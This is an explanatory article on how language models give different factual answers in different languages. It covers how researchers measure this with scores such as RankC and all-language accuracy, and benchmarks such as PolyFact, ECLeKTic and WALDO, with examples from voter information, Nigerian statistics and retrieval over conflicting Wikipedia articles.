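# When AI models state different facts in different languages, and who can catch it

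## What does it mean for a model to state different facts in different languages?

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to write more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The same model usually answers in dozens of languages, but it can give factually different answers to the same question when people ask it in different languages. This is called cross-lingual inconsistency. It most affects people who read little or no English, since they often have the least material to check an answer against.

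In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group, put voting questions to six models in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that one question was whether Pennsylvania voters are told about a mistake on their mail-in ballot. In at least one of the two languages, every model gave the outdated answer that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could by itself get the ballot rejected. A court ruling in 2025 had ended that rule. This was one of the four questions with the worst results, each of which got between seven and nine outdated or inaccurate answers out of twelve. Since all six models gave at least one such answer to the Pennsylvania question, at least three of them must have been wrong in only one language.

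Suppose a voter who reads only Spanish gets the old rule. The answer is fluent and relevant, and it was true until recently. The sign of a problem would be a different answer in English, which this voter never asks for and could not read. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as judges of factual claims, states that "nothing in the answer reveals the problem". An English reader who gets the old rule in English is in the same position.

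### Five cases that look alike

Two answers can differ for quite different reasons, and a count of "inconsistencies" that lumps them together is hard to interpret.

In the simplest case, a model gives a false answer in one language and the correct answer in another. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about Nigeria, uses the example of the country's total fertility rate in 2023 (roughly, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime). A model might give the right figure in English and a wrong one in Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's major languages. The paper calls this a language effect and distinguishes it from a knowledge effect, where the model never learned the figure and is wrong in every language. The two can be hard to distinguish from outside, because a model that never learned the figure may also guess differently in each language.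 English can also be the language that produces the wrong answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that reaches a wrong answer by reasoning in English and the right one by reasoning in Japanese.

An answer can also mislead a reader when every sentence in it is true. De la Fuente and colleagues used a separate category for answers that were basically correct but could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. For example, Utah requires voters to fill in a four-digit identification field on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. Suppose the English answer mentions the signature check and the Spanish answer mentions only the four-digit requirement. A Spanish-reading voter who forgot the digits may conclude that their vote won't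 count, and a fact-checker who checked each line of the Spanish answer would find no error.

Chance produces differences too. A chatbot normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same question in the same language can get different answers on different runs. If a model gives Pennsylvania's old rule in three runs out of ten in both English and Spanish, and is asked once in each language, its two answers will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though the language makes no difference. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once per model and language and warn about this problem, so the Pennsylvania answers do not establish that any one model would repeat its split. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, avoids the problem by asking each question ten times at each of two settings for randomness, then comparing the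 spread of answers between languages.

A translation is judged against its source text, and it is wrong if it departs from that text, even if what it says is true. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports an arithmetic question from a standard test in which a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of the price. The German version says "jedes weitere Glas", which means "each additional glass", so four glasses cost $16 in English and $14 in German. The error was in the test itself, so a model that solved the German version correctly would be marked wrong. Models also make translation errors, sometimes where the reader can't see them. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a model that worked through a non-English problem in English and changed two letters for each person into two letters in total. Any comparison between languages therefore depends on parallel questions, which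 are versions of a question that mean the same thing in each language. A mistranslated question makes the comparison invalid before the model answers.

Some differences are appropriate because the right answer depends on the country. The emergency number, for example, is 911 in the United States and 112 in Spain. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built a test entirely from questions like this, including one about the legal drinking age, and deliberately named no country in them. A model that answers 911 in English and 112 in German has made a reasonable guess about where the reader lives, but language doesn't always identify the country. Mexico also uses 911, so a question in Spanish doesn't settle which number is right, and French is an official language in 29 countries.

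People with two nationalities raise a similar problem. Boris Spassky, the Soviet-born world chess champion, became a French citizen, and Manev's question set accepts France as a correct answer for his citizenship. If a model gives France in Spanish and Russia in English, neither answer is false, but each reader learns of only one nationality. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) classifies such a difference as cultural if both statements can be valid in different regions, societies or traditions, and as a contradiction if one statement denies what the other asserts.

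That rule is easy to apply to 911 and 112 but harder to apply to a disputed border. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir and deny each other's claims, so a one-line answer about which country it belongs to takes a side in any language. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where's Waldo?* that when the evidence cannot settle a conflict, a model should show the conflict in every language rather than give each group of readers a different account. That seems right for borders, and probably for Spassky as well.

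### Where the imbalance comes from

A model is first trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the right fragment slightly more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the model can complete "the capital of Azerbaijan is" with "Baku" without anyone entering that fact in a table, because the pairing occurs many times in the text, in many wordings.

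A model therefore gets only as much practice with a fact in a given language as its training text in that language provides. If a fact appears constantly in English but almost never in Igbo, another major Nigerian language, the model may still state it in Igbo, but only if what it learned in English carries over. How well that works depends on the model's internal workings. A recalled fact is one that a model states from training alone, without searching or reading a document. The Pennsylvania answers may not count as recalled facts, since the models could search the web.

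After a model has learned from its main body of text, developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They use example conversations, ratings of the model's replies and other feedback to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training affects which of several possible answers a model gives, for instance one country's emergency number or a list of several. That is why Mor-Lan and colleagues test models both before and after instruction training. Some researchers also use this stage to train models directly to give consistent answers across languages, as in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

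A low-resource language has little digital text for training models or checking their claims, even if it has many speakers. Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin have tens to hundreds of millions of speakers, yet Afolabi and colleagues report that their Wikipedias have between ten and a thousand times fewer articles than those of high-resource languages with as many speakers. The Nigerian Pidgin Wikipedia has about 1,600 articles. Companies seldom publish the language mix of their training text, so researchers use Wikipedia as a rough stand-in for the web at large. Article counts don't show, for example, that a model that has learned English can understand much of Nigerian Pidgin, which grew out of English.

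When a language has a small Wikipedia, a model has less to learn from and readers have fewer places to look things up, so errors are more likely and harder to spot.

### Agreeing is not the same as being right

A model is consistent if its answers match across languages, and accurate if they are true. On a question with one right answer, a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, but a consistent model can be wrong. On the Pennsylvania question, for example, a model that gives the old ballot rule in both English and Spanish is consistent. If six models gave seven to nine wrong answers between them, and each gave at least one, then one to three of the models were wrong in both languages.

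Liu and colleagues define consistency by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers when it is asked the same question in two languages. The answers in the second language are translated back into the first so that the two distributions can be compared. The model is consistent on that question if the distributions differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, ε, after an adjustment for one being flatter than the other. If ε = 0, the adjusted distributions must be identical. This definition accounts for chance because it compares probabilities rather than two single replies, but it does not consider whether the answers are true.

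Equal accuracy can hide inconsistency just as well. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly in English and 60 in Hausa. They may be the same 60. They may also overlap in as few as 20, and then 80 of the questions get a right answer in one language only. All-language accuracy, the share of facts a model gets right in every language tested, is 60% in the one case and 20% in the other, while an ordinary table of scores would show the same two numbers for both. For this reason von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, count the facts a model gets right in every language separately from those it gets wrong in every language. (They also use RankC, a score for how similarly a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages, right or wrong.)

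A model can be consistent across languages and still be wrong in all of them. Diskind and colleagues hold that consistency has value of its own, because other software can build on a model that behaves predictably. Consistency also matters for checking, because when a question has one true answer and a model gives different answers in two languages, at least one is wrong. Anyone who sees both answers knows to look further. Agreement alone doesn't show that an answer is right, so if a model became more consistent without becoming more accurate, people checking it would lose a useful warning sign.

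### Who is in a position to check

Verification means that a person checks a model's claim against evidence other than the model's own assurance, for example by looking up the ballot rule on Pennsylvania's official election website. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is not verification, and neither is asking it again in another language, though a mismatch would be a good reason to verify the claim. Overreliance means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong.

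To verify a claim, a person needs evidence they can find and read. Nigeria's demographic survey reports are in English. A Yorùbá speaker who reads no English can ask a chatbot in Yorùbá for the country's fertility rate and will get a reply in Yorùbá, but can't easily check it against the survey.

The oversight gap is the difference between language groups in how likely someone is to notice and correct a model's error. It is separate from the error rate. Suppose a model makes 10 errors per 100 answers in both English and Hausa, and readers correct five of the English errors but only one of the Hausa errors. Five errors then remain uncorrected in English and nine in Hausa, although the model is equally accurate in both. If the model instead makes 20 errors per 100 answers in Hausa, and readers still correct one in ten, 18 remain. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the disadvantages do combine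 in this way. In their account, the users whom models serve worst have the fewest alternatives, because where the major services are restricted or too expensive, people fall back on regional systems trained on far less data.

Readers and developers check a model's answers in different ways. A reader has one answer in one language, usually just when they need it, and finding a mistake helps nobody else unless the reader reports it. A developer can ask the model parallel questions in thirty languages, repeat each one ten times, and change the model for everyone. But the developer has to know the right answers and needs a person or a tool that can judge a reply in Igbo. For *NaijaFacts*, native speakers wrote the questions and took the Nigerian answers from official statistics, and another language model, Claude Opus 5, graded the replies. Afolabi and colleagues left human graders and a second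 judge to future work, so if Claude Opus 5 misreads an Igbo reply, the score will include that error.

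## How often do recalled facts change with the language, and how is that measured?

There is no single rate, and results from different tests can't be compared directly, because the tests use different facts and formats and, above all, because researchers disagree about what to count. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, answered four-option questions about 2,039 facts in twelve languages. It chose the right option for 69% of the facts in English and 33% in Bengali, but it was right in all twelve languages for only 5%. GPT-5, a much stronger model from 2025, scored 51% on a harder test, which gives credit only if the model is right both in the language where the fact mainly appears and in the language of the question.

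### From rewording to translation

Early studies used fill-in-the-blank sentences. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, gave two early multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, pairs of sentences such as "Albert Einstein was born in ___" and "Albert Einstein is originally from ___". They counted how often a model filled both blanks with the same answer, testing each of 46 languages separately. Their score therefore measures whether a model's Greek answers agree with each other, but not whether they agree with its English answers.

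In English, mBERT's answers matched for 53% of the pairs, so rewording a question changed the answer almost half the time. Averaged over all the languages, both models' answers matched for 43% of the pairs. Translating a question also rewords it, so some of the differences that later studies attribute to language may come from wording.

In Japanese, mBERT's answers matched each other 52% of the time, nearly as often as in English, but only 15% of them were right. The model often filled the blanks with the same common word. When Fierro and Søgaard counted only pairs of answers that matched and were right, the rate was 10% in Japanese and 28% in English.

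A year later, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, compared answers between languages. They kept only questions that existed in every language they tested, which left about 6,800 questions in 17 languages and 3,070 in 53. Each came with about ten candidate answers. ("Steve Jobs worked for ___" had Apple, Nintendo, Berlin, the BBC and six others.)

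An older measure, which Qi and colleagues credit to Jiang and colleagues in 2020, is the share of facts a model gets right in both of two languages, out of those it gets right in at least one. For mBERT, that share peaked at 34%, between English and Dutch. The measure doesn't count matching wrong answers, so an inaccurate model looks inconsistent even if it makes the same mistakes in every language. Qi and colleagues wanted a score that measured consistency separately from accuracy.

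### Comparing whole rankings

Their score, RankC, uses the order in which a model ranks all the candidates. For each question, the model's probabilities put the N candidates in order in each language. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. P@1 is 1 if the first choices match and 0 if they don't, while P@N is always 1. RankC is a weighted average of these shares, averaged again over all the questions:

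RankC = mean over questions of (w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N)

w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0)

Each weight is about 2.72 times the next one, so the top of the ranking counts most. With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a model ranks three answers A, B, C in English and B, A, C in Spanish. The first choices differ, so P@1 = 0. The top two contain the same answers, so P@2 = 1. P@3 is always 1 because the top three include every candidate. RankC is then 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

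In an example from Qi and colleagues, a model is asked for the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The two rankings score 0.88 for consistency, although both wrongly put Italian ahead of English, the film's original language.

With ten candidates, two languages whose first choices always match have a RankC of at least 0.63, and Qi and colleagues treat scores around that level or above as highly consistent. Unrelated rankings score above zero because two random rankings of N candidates share, on average, a fraction j/N of their top j. For ten candidates, this gives a RankC of about 0.16. Qi and colleagues found averages of 0.32 for both XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large and 0.25 for BLOOM-3b, so BLOOM-3b's rankings in different languages were closer to unrelated than to identical.

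Random rankings get a higher RankC score when there are fewer candidates (about 0.38 with four), so scores from different tests are hard to compare. Von Rad and colleagues report 0.62 for Qwen-2.5-7B on their own four-option questions and 0.44 on the ten-candidate questions. If the scores are rescaled so that random rankings get 0 and identical ones get 1, they become roughly 0.40 and 0.33, and most of the difference disappears.

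High average consistency between two languages can also hide large disagreements on individual facts. BLOOM-3b's most consistent pair of languages was Russian and Ukrainian, yet the model's answer for where David Cameron worked was London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian.

Other researchers have had to address this paper's conclusion that larger models are more accurate but no more consistent. Qi and colleagues tested BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Over that range, accuracy rose from 21% to 28% and RankC from 0.23 to 0.26, which suggests that the larger models were in fact slightly more consistent. Even the largest BLOOM they tested was a small model.

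RankC has not shown how often the facts recalled by the strongest models change with the language, because it requires the probability of every candidate answer, and the companies that run those models generally don't reveal probabilities. Tests of GPT-5 and similar models have to rely on the answers alone.

### Right in all twelve languages

Von Rad and colleagues published PolyFact in June 2026 to compare ways of training models for consistency. It contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, such as who directed a film or which country a person is a citizen of. Each fact has the same four-option question in twelve languages. The researchers set aside 2,039 facts for testing. A model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest average probability, so answers don't vary randomly between runs.

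They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, which has a multilingual training mix, and OLMo-2-7B, which learned mostly from English. A model that guesses would get 25%.

| Language | Qwen-2.5-7B, % right | OLMo-2-7B, % right |
|---|---|---|
| English | 68.6 | 75.6 |
| French | 60.9 | 56.9 |
| German | 60.6 | 56.3 |
| Indonesian | 59.2 | 52.1 |
| Portuguese | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Spanish | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| Chinese | 48.6 | 28.0 |
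| Russian | 48.5 | 36.7 |
| Japanese | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| Arabic | 39.6 | 25.7 |
| Swahili | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Bengali | 33.1 | 26.1 |
| All twelve at once | 5.3 | 1.7 |

von Rad and colleagues summarise Qwen's results as 54.2% in nine higher-resource languages and 42.3% in three lower-resource ones, namely Indonesian, Swahili and Bengali. That summary is kind to the lower-resource group. Indonesian does as well as Portuguese, and without it the average drops to 33.9%. Arabic, meanwhile, sits in the higher-resource group with 39.6%, and OLMo's Arabic answers are barely distinguishable from guesses.

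The bottom row shows all-language accuracy, the share of facts a model gets right in all twelve languages. If getting a fact right in one language had no bearing on getting it right in another, Qwen's all-language accuracy would be the product of its twelve accuracies, which is 0.02%, or about half a fact out of 2,039. It is actually 5.3%, or about 108 facts. The facts Qwen gets right in different languages therefore overlap a great deal, but it still gets 94.7% of the 2,039 facts wrong in at least one language.

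Some agreement between languages can come from shortcuts instead of knowledge. In an earlier version of PolyFact, a program scored 70% by ignoring the question and picking whichever option was most often the right answer to other questions. This shortcut works equally well in any language, so a model that had learned it would have looked both knowledgeable and consistent. After von Rad and colleagues reselected all the wrong options, the program's score fell to 29%.

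The 5.3% also comes from a strict measure. All-language accuracy can't exceed accuracy in the weakest language, and adding a language can lower it but never raise it, so a score for twelve languages isn't comparable with a score for six. Qwen is not far above chance in Swahili and Bengali. If it picked answers at random in those two, a question it always answered correctly in the other ten would count as correct in all twelve only one time in sixteen. The 5.3% may therefore reflect Qwen's weakness in those two languages as much as any disagreement among the other ten.

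Bad translations lower it too. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the non-English test questions and found faults in 3.85% of them. Each fact has eleven non-English versions, so if the faults fell at random, about 35% of the facts would have had at least one faulty question. Von Rad and colleagues repaired these, ran a second review and dropped another 484 facts. Language models did most of this checking. People labelled a sample of questions in seven languages during the first audit, but those languages did not include Swahili or Bengali, where accuracy is lowest.

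A question with four answer options is also easier than the same question in a chat window. On a different set of facts, without options, OLMo-2-7B completed 63% correctly in English, 10% in Chinese and 8% in Arabic. A program marked these answers by comparing them with the expected word in the target language. In Spanish, the model sometimes wrote "London" instead of "Londres", which counted as an error even though most Spanish readers would understand it.

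### Starting from the English answer

Ahmad and colleagues measure what they call directional consistency, the share of the claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language. They tested eight models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish), and used half of the claims for the final scores. The average score was 0.843, so for every 100 claims a model got right in English, it got about 16 wrong in the other language on average. Scores ranged from 0.715 for Mistral-7B to 0.903 for Qwen-32B.

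These were true-or-false claims, so random guessing would preserve half of the correct answers. If a model either carries over its English answer or guesses at random, a score of 0.843 means that it carried over 69% of its correct answers, and Mistral-7B's 0.715 means 43%. This correction is crude, since guesses may favour "true" or "false", but the uncorrected scores certainly overstate how many correct answers the models carry over.

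The measure also treats English as the standard, so facts that a model recalls in another language, such as Turkish, but not in English don't affect its directional consistency.

On this measure, larger models mostly do better. Llama's score rises from 0.750 with 3 billion parameters to 0.895 with 70 billion, and Mistral's from 0.715 with 7 billion to 0.883 with 24 billion. Gemma is an exception, falling from 0.879 with 9 billion to 0.839 with 27 billion. This doesn't really contradict Qi and colleagues, because directional consistency is tied to accuracy and RankC isn't. A model that is right 95% of the time in both languages must have a directional consistency of at least 0.947, no matter which questions it gets wrong in each.

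### Facts that only one Wikipedia records

When a model correctly names the capital of Azerbaijan in Spanish, it may have learned the answer from Spanish text, so a test that uses widely known facts can't show whether knowledge moved from one language to another. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate this transfer in *ECLEKTIC* by looking for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. Their example is the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films.

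Google's Gemini model wrote a question and an answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators kept those that made sense without the article and were of particular interest to speakers of the article's language. They also added context that foreign readers would need, such as changing "Survivor" to the Israeli adaptation of "Survivor". After machine translation and another round of human checks, there were 384 questions in each of twelve languages, or 4,608 in all. The source language of each question is the one that has the article, and the other eleven are target languages.

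A model could fail such a question by misunderstanding it, so Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the original article in the source language. Its success rate rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, so the questions are answerable and the difficulty is in recalling the facts.

The design assumes that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a subject, a model's training data will contain little about it in that language, but that won't always hold. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) mention a question from the Hindi set about Pavagadh, a place whose name also appears on English and Korean web pages. Models answered it correctly in almost every language.

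Researchers have scored this test in three ways. Goldman and colleagues' main score is the share of cases in which a model is right in both the source and the target language. They also report a "transfer score", which is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also got right in the target language. Piratla and colleagues instead use "transfer score" for the share right in both languages. Diskind and colleagues count only whether the answer in the target language is right. Results from Piratla and colleagues show that the choice of score makes a large difference. The last row is an estimate, calculated by dividing the share right in both languages by the share right in the source language.

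| What counts as success | GPT-5, % | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the source language | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| Right in the target language | 58.6 | 58.9 |
| Right in both | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Right in the target language, if right in the source language | about 79 | about 76 |

GPT-5 scored 50.9, but most of its lost points don't reflect a failure to carry facts between languages. It got 35.4% of the questions wrong in the source language, so it could have scored at most 64.6. It lost only the remaining 14 points or so by failing to carry over facts it had recalled correctly in the source language.

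The conditional score in the last row is closer to what most people mean by transfer, but it can make a weak model look better than it is. A model that knows only 20 of the facts and gives all 20 correctly in every language would score 100%.

In the table, GPT-5 was right in the target language 58.6% of the time, but right in both languages only 50.9% of the time. So in nearly 8% of cases, it answered correctly in a language that supposedly has little text on the subject, but incorrectly in the language that has the article. Some of these facts may be better known abroad than the test design allows for. Other cases are probably luck, since a model with low confidence can get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next.

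Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 on ECLeKTic, from 0.5 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. The share of questions answered correctly in both languages kept rising with size, but the conditional score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. The bigger models did better mainly because they knew more facts in the source language. Qi and colleagues had found much the same pattern with BLOOM.

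Newer generations of models have done better than size alone would suggest. GPT-4o had a conditional score of 67% in the tests by Goldman and colleagues, against roughly 79% for GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65%, against roughly 76% for 2.5 Pro. The two papers graded answers differently, and the questions have been public since 2025, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both newer models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so these scores don't measure how well the best models do now.

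Piratla and colleagues also split the results by how much text a language has, grouping English with Chinese and Hebrew with Indonesian. For English and Chinese facts, GPT-5 was right in both languages 45.8% of the time when the second language was the other large one, and 45.3% when it was Hebrew or Indonesian. Its lowest score, 38.5%, was for Hebrew and Indonesian facts asked about in English or Chinese, so on this test English and Chinese readers asking about other countries fare worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored lowest in that direction, at 36.6%, but by a small margin.

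These splits are based on 74 questions from the larger languages and 60 from the smaller ones, so a few lucky answers could shift them by several points. Hebrew and Indonesian are smaller only in comparison with English and Chinese. ECLeKTic has no language with as little text as Igbo or Hausa, so it can't show how GPT-5 performs for their speakers.

### Asking the same question ten times

Manev asked four models (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick) the same questions in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. To separate an effect of language from chance, Manev repeated each question ten times in each language at each of two randomness settings. Each set of ten answers forms a distribution, such as seven for France and three for Russia.

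Manev compares two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance. The calculation averages the two distributions, measures how far each one is from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If a model says Boris Spassky was a citizen of France in seven of ten Spanish answers and three of ten English answers, and says Russia in the rest, the distance between the two languages is 0.34.

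The average distance was lowest for capital cities, at 0.125, compared with 0.363 for religions, 0.397 for cities of origin and 0.405 for occupations. Between pairs of languages, the average ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean.

None of these figures is an error rate, because Manev deliberately chose kinds of facts that can have several right answers. If a film star is both an actor and a producer, a model can prefer "actor" in German and "producer" in Korean without being wrong. Countries usually have only one capital, so two different answers about a capital are much less likely to both be right.

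Ten answers per language is also a small sample. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers in both languages, the two sets of ten will still seldom split exactly the same way. The distance between them will average about 0.15, which is more than Manev found for capitals. With five equally likely answers, it will average about 0.4, the same as Manev found for occupations. Real answers are rarely spread so evenly, so the occupation result may not be all noise. But chance alone would also produce low distances for capitals and high ones for occupations.

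Manev argues that the differences are systematic because they appear at both settings for randomness. That isn't very persuasive, since sampling noise would also appear at both. The variation across language pairs is better evidence, because every pair covers the same facts. But if a model's Korean answers vary more than its Spanish ones, that alone will make Korean look further from every other language.

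A model's answers can vary even within one language, so a researcher needs to compare each language with itself. The researcher can ask a question ten times in English, then ten more times, and compute the distance between the two batches. If the distance between the English and Korean answers is no larger, there is no sign that the language matters. The researcher also has to compare two batches in Korean, because answers can vary more in one language than in the other.

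Suppose, for instance, that a model gives the right year for some event nine times out of ten in English and seven times out of ten in Swahili, and the same wrong year otherwise. One English answer and one Swahili answer will differ 34% of the time. Two English answers will differ 18% of the time, and two Swahili answers 42% of the time. So Swahili agrees with English more often than it agrees with itself, and the model's most common answer is right in both languages. A report of "34% inconsistency" would be badly misleading about the cause. Yet people who ask in Swahili still get the wrong year three times as often, and they are no better off because the explanation is scatter. (Piratla and colleagues attribute most of the gap on ECLeKTic to scatter of this kind.)

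Turning the randomness off can mislead researchers about what a model recalls. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was established. The right answer is 1992. At the normal setting the answers varied but averaged 1991.7, while with randomness off the model answered 1986 every time. A researcher who saw only the second result would have taken 1986 to be the model's settled answer.

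Studies also need to check how much answers change with wording within one language. Fierro and Søgaard found that mBERT often changed its answer when an English sentence was rephrased, so a gap between English and Swahili is weak evidence of a language effect unless it is larger than the gap between two English phrasings. Manev's method partly accounts for this by using one of five wordings at random in each run.

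## What happens when a model reads sources that disagree across languages?

A chatbot can give different answers in different languages even when it searches the web or works from documents a user supplies, and so doesn't have to rely on recalled facts. This happens because the language of the question affects which sources it gets and which of them it follows.

Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation. A search program converts the question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for every passage in a collection. It ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, then passes the top few to the language model with the question. The model writes its answer as usual, one word fragment at a time, but the text it continues now includes the passages. No step checks the passages for contradictions unless a developer adds one.

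Search tends to favour documents in the language of the question. *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2025) tested this with documents about a festival on an invented planet and a war between two invented families, so that no model could already know the facts. Every document existed in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, so a search that ignored language would have returned about 20% of its results in the question's language. Across eight search models, an average of 68% of the top ten results were in that language.

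The effect is smaller with real pages. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, searched Wikipedia for passages about disputed territories. OpenAI's search model was 1.29 times as likely to return a passage in the question's language as one in another language. For M3, an open model, the figure was 1.64. The imbalance was extreme for English questions, where 94% of the passages found were in English even when the search covered the languages of all the countries involved.

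### Missing facts and conflicting facts

Sharma and colleagues also tested how models answer after the search. They gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus two documents, usually in different languages, and asked about their contents. On average, 42% of the answers came from a document in the question's language, 30% came from one in another language, and only 9% drew on both.

Within those averages, a document's language mattered mainly when the documents contradicted each other. In those cases, 35% of answers came from documents in the question's language and 12% from the others. When only one document contained the fact, the shares were 41% and 40%.

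These were older models reading machine-translated stories about an imaginary planet. In October 2026, Ki and colleagues reported the same pattern in newer models reading real Wikipedia articles. They call a model's tendency to follow documents in the language of the question "query-language preference", and they test for it with WALDO.

WALDO is built from edits that volunteers have made since 2020 to Wikipedia in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali. Simple filters and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, picked out edits that added a fact missing from the English article on the same subject. About 0.3% of edits qualified. GPT-5.6 Terra then wrote a question and answer about each fact, in English and in the language of the edit, and added a conflicting version of the fact to a copy of the English article. In one example, Ruud van Nistelrooy takes over as Manchester United's interim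 manager in October 2024 in the Chinese article and in September in the altered English one.

The finished set has 11,888 questions, but Ki and colleagues tested each model only on facts dated after its training data ended, and only on questions it got wrong in both languages without any documents. That left 968 questions for GPT-5.5. Each model then received both articles, in random order, with the question in one language or the other. Since the articles stayed the same, a systematic difference between the answers must come from the language of the question.

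The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the original fact when the question was in the language of the article that contained it. The first two columns of figures are averages over the five languages. The last column comes from a control in which the English article had the original fact and the other article had the altered one.

| Model | Fact missing from English | Articles conflict | Articles conflict, versions swapped |
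|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 68.3 | 56.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.3 | 52.4 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.0 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 69.0 | 65.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.2 | 52.3 | 45.1 |

When the English article merely lacked the fact, the strongest models found it in the other article, whatever language the question was in. GPT-5.5 was right at least 95% of the time in every case. The three models at the bottom of the table did worse when the question was in English. Ki and colleagues present this as a difference between open and closed models, but all three open models have only 8 billion parameters, so their size may explain the gap instead.

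When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the one in the question's language, with an average gap of 55.7 points. GPT-5.5 had the second-largest gap, although it had done almost perfectly when one article only left the fact out. For Japanese facts, it gave the Japanese article's answer to 97% of the questions in Japanese but only 25% when the same questions were in English, so its answer changed for at least 72% of them. Poor Japanese can't explain this, because GPT-5.5 could use the Japanese article to answer an English question as long as the English article didn't contradict it.

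The gap was about as large after the swap, so speakers of each language tend to get the version written in their own language, whether it is true or false. The swap was needed because the altered fact had always been in the English article, and the models might have been reacting to something about English articles or altered text. When both articles contained the same fact, the gap for GPT-5.5 almost vanished (0.4 points). It was 68.1 points on a sample of 100 conflicting questions for which Ki and colleagues added four pages from a web search.

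For the three open models, Ki and colleagues also measured the probability of the original answer, which could reveal a preference even when the model's reply stayed the same. With conflicting articles, this probability was 28.0 points higher for a Bengali question than for an English one, compared with 12.6 points for French. This is weak evidence that a language with less text is at a special disadvantage. The measure uses the answer written in Bengali, and a model normally replies to an English question in English, so the probability would drop even without a conflict. The Bengali gap was already 18.3 points when the English article lacked the fact rather than contradicting it. The models' actual answers showed no clear pattern by how much text a language has.

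### Do models mention the conflict?

WALDO's instructions were to write one sentence citing one document, so models had little room to point out a disagreement. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) examined whether models would point one out. They hid two contradictory sentences in collections of real news articles in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. In one article, for example, the original lead vocalist of the invented band Cinderfax is John Delcroft, and in another he is John Ashwren. They then asked twelve models who the vocalist was.

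With about 1,000 words of news in two languages, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 runs. But the prompt told it to "Answer with only the full name", so the result partly reflects how well it follows instructions. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that sentence and included collections in a single language, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of runs (1,113 of 3,000), up from 2 in 3,000 with the sentence. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, gave both in 12%, and in only 0.4% when the collection grew to 25,000 words. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 left out one of the names in most runs, on a text that a person could read in five minutes. The models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, and more might help. Östling and Kurfalı cite a study in which top models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them.

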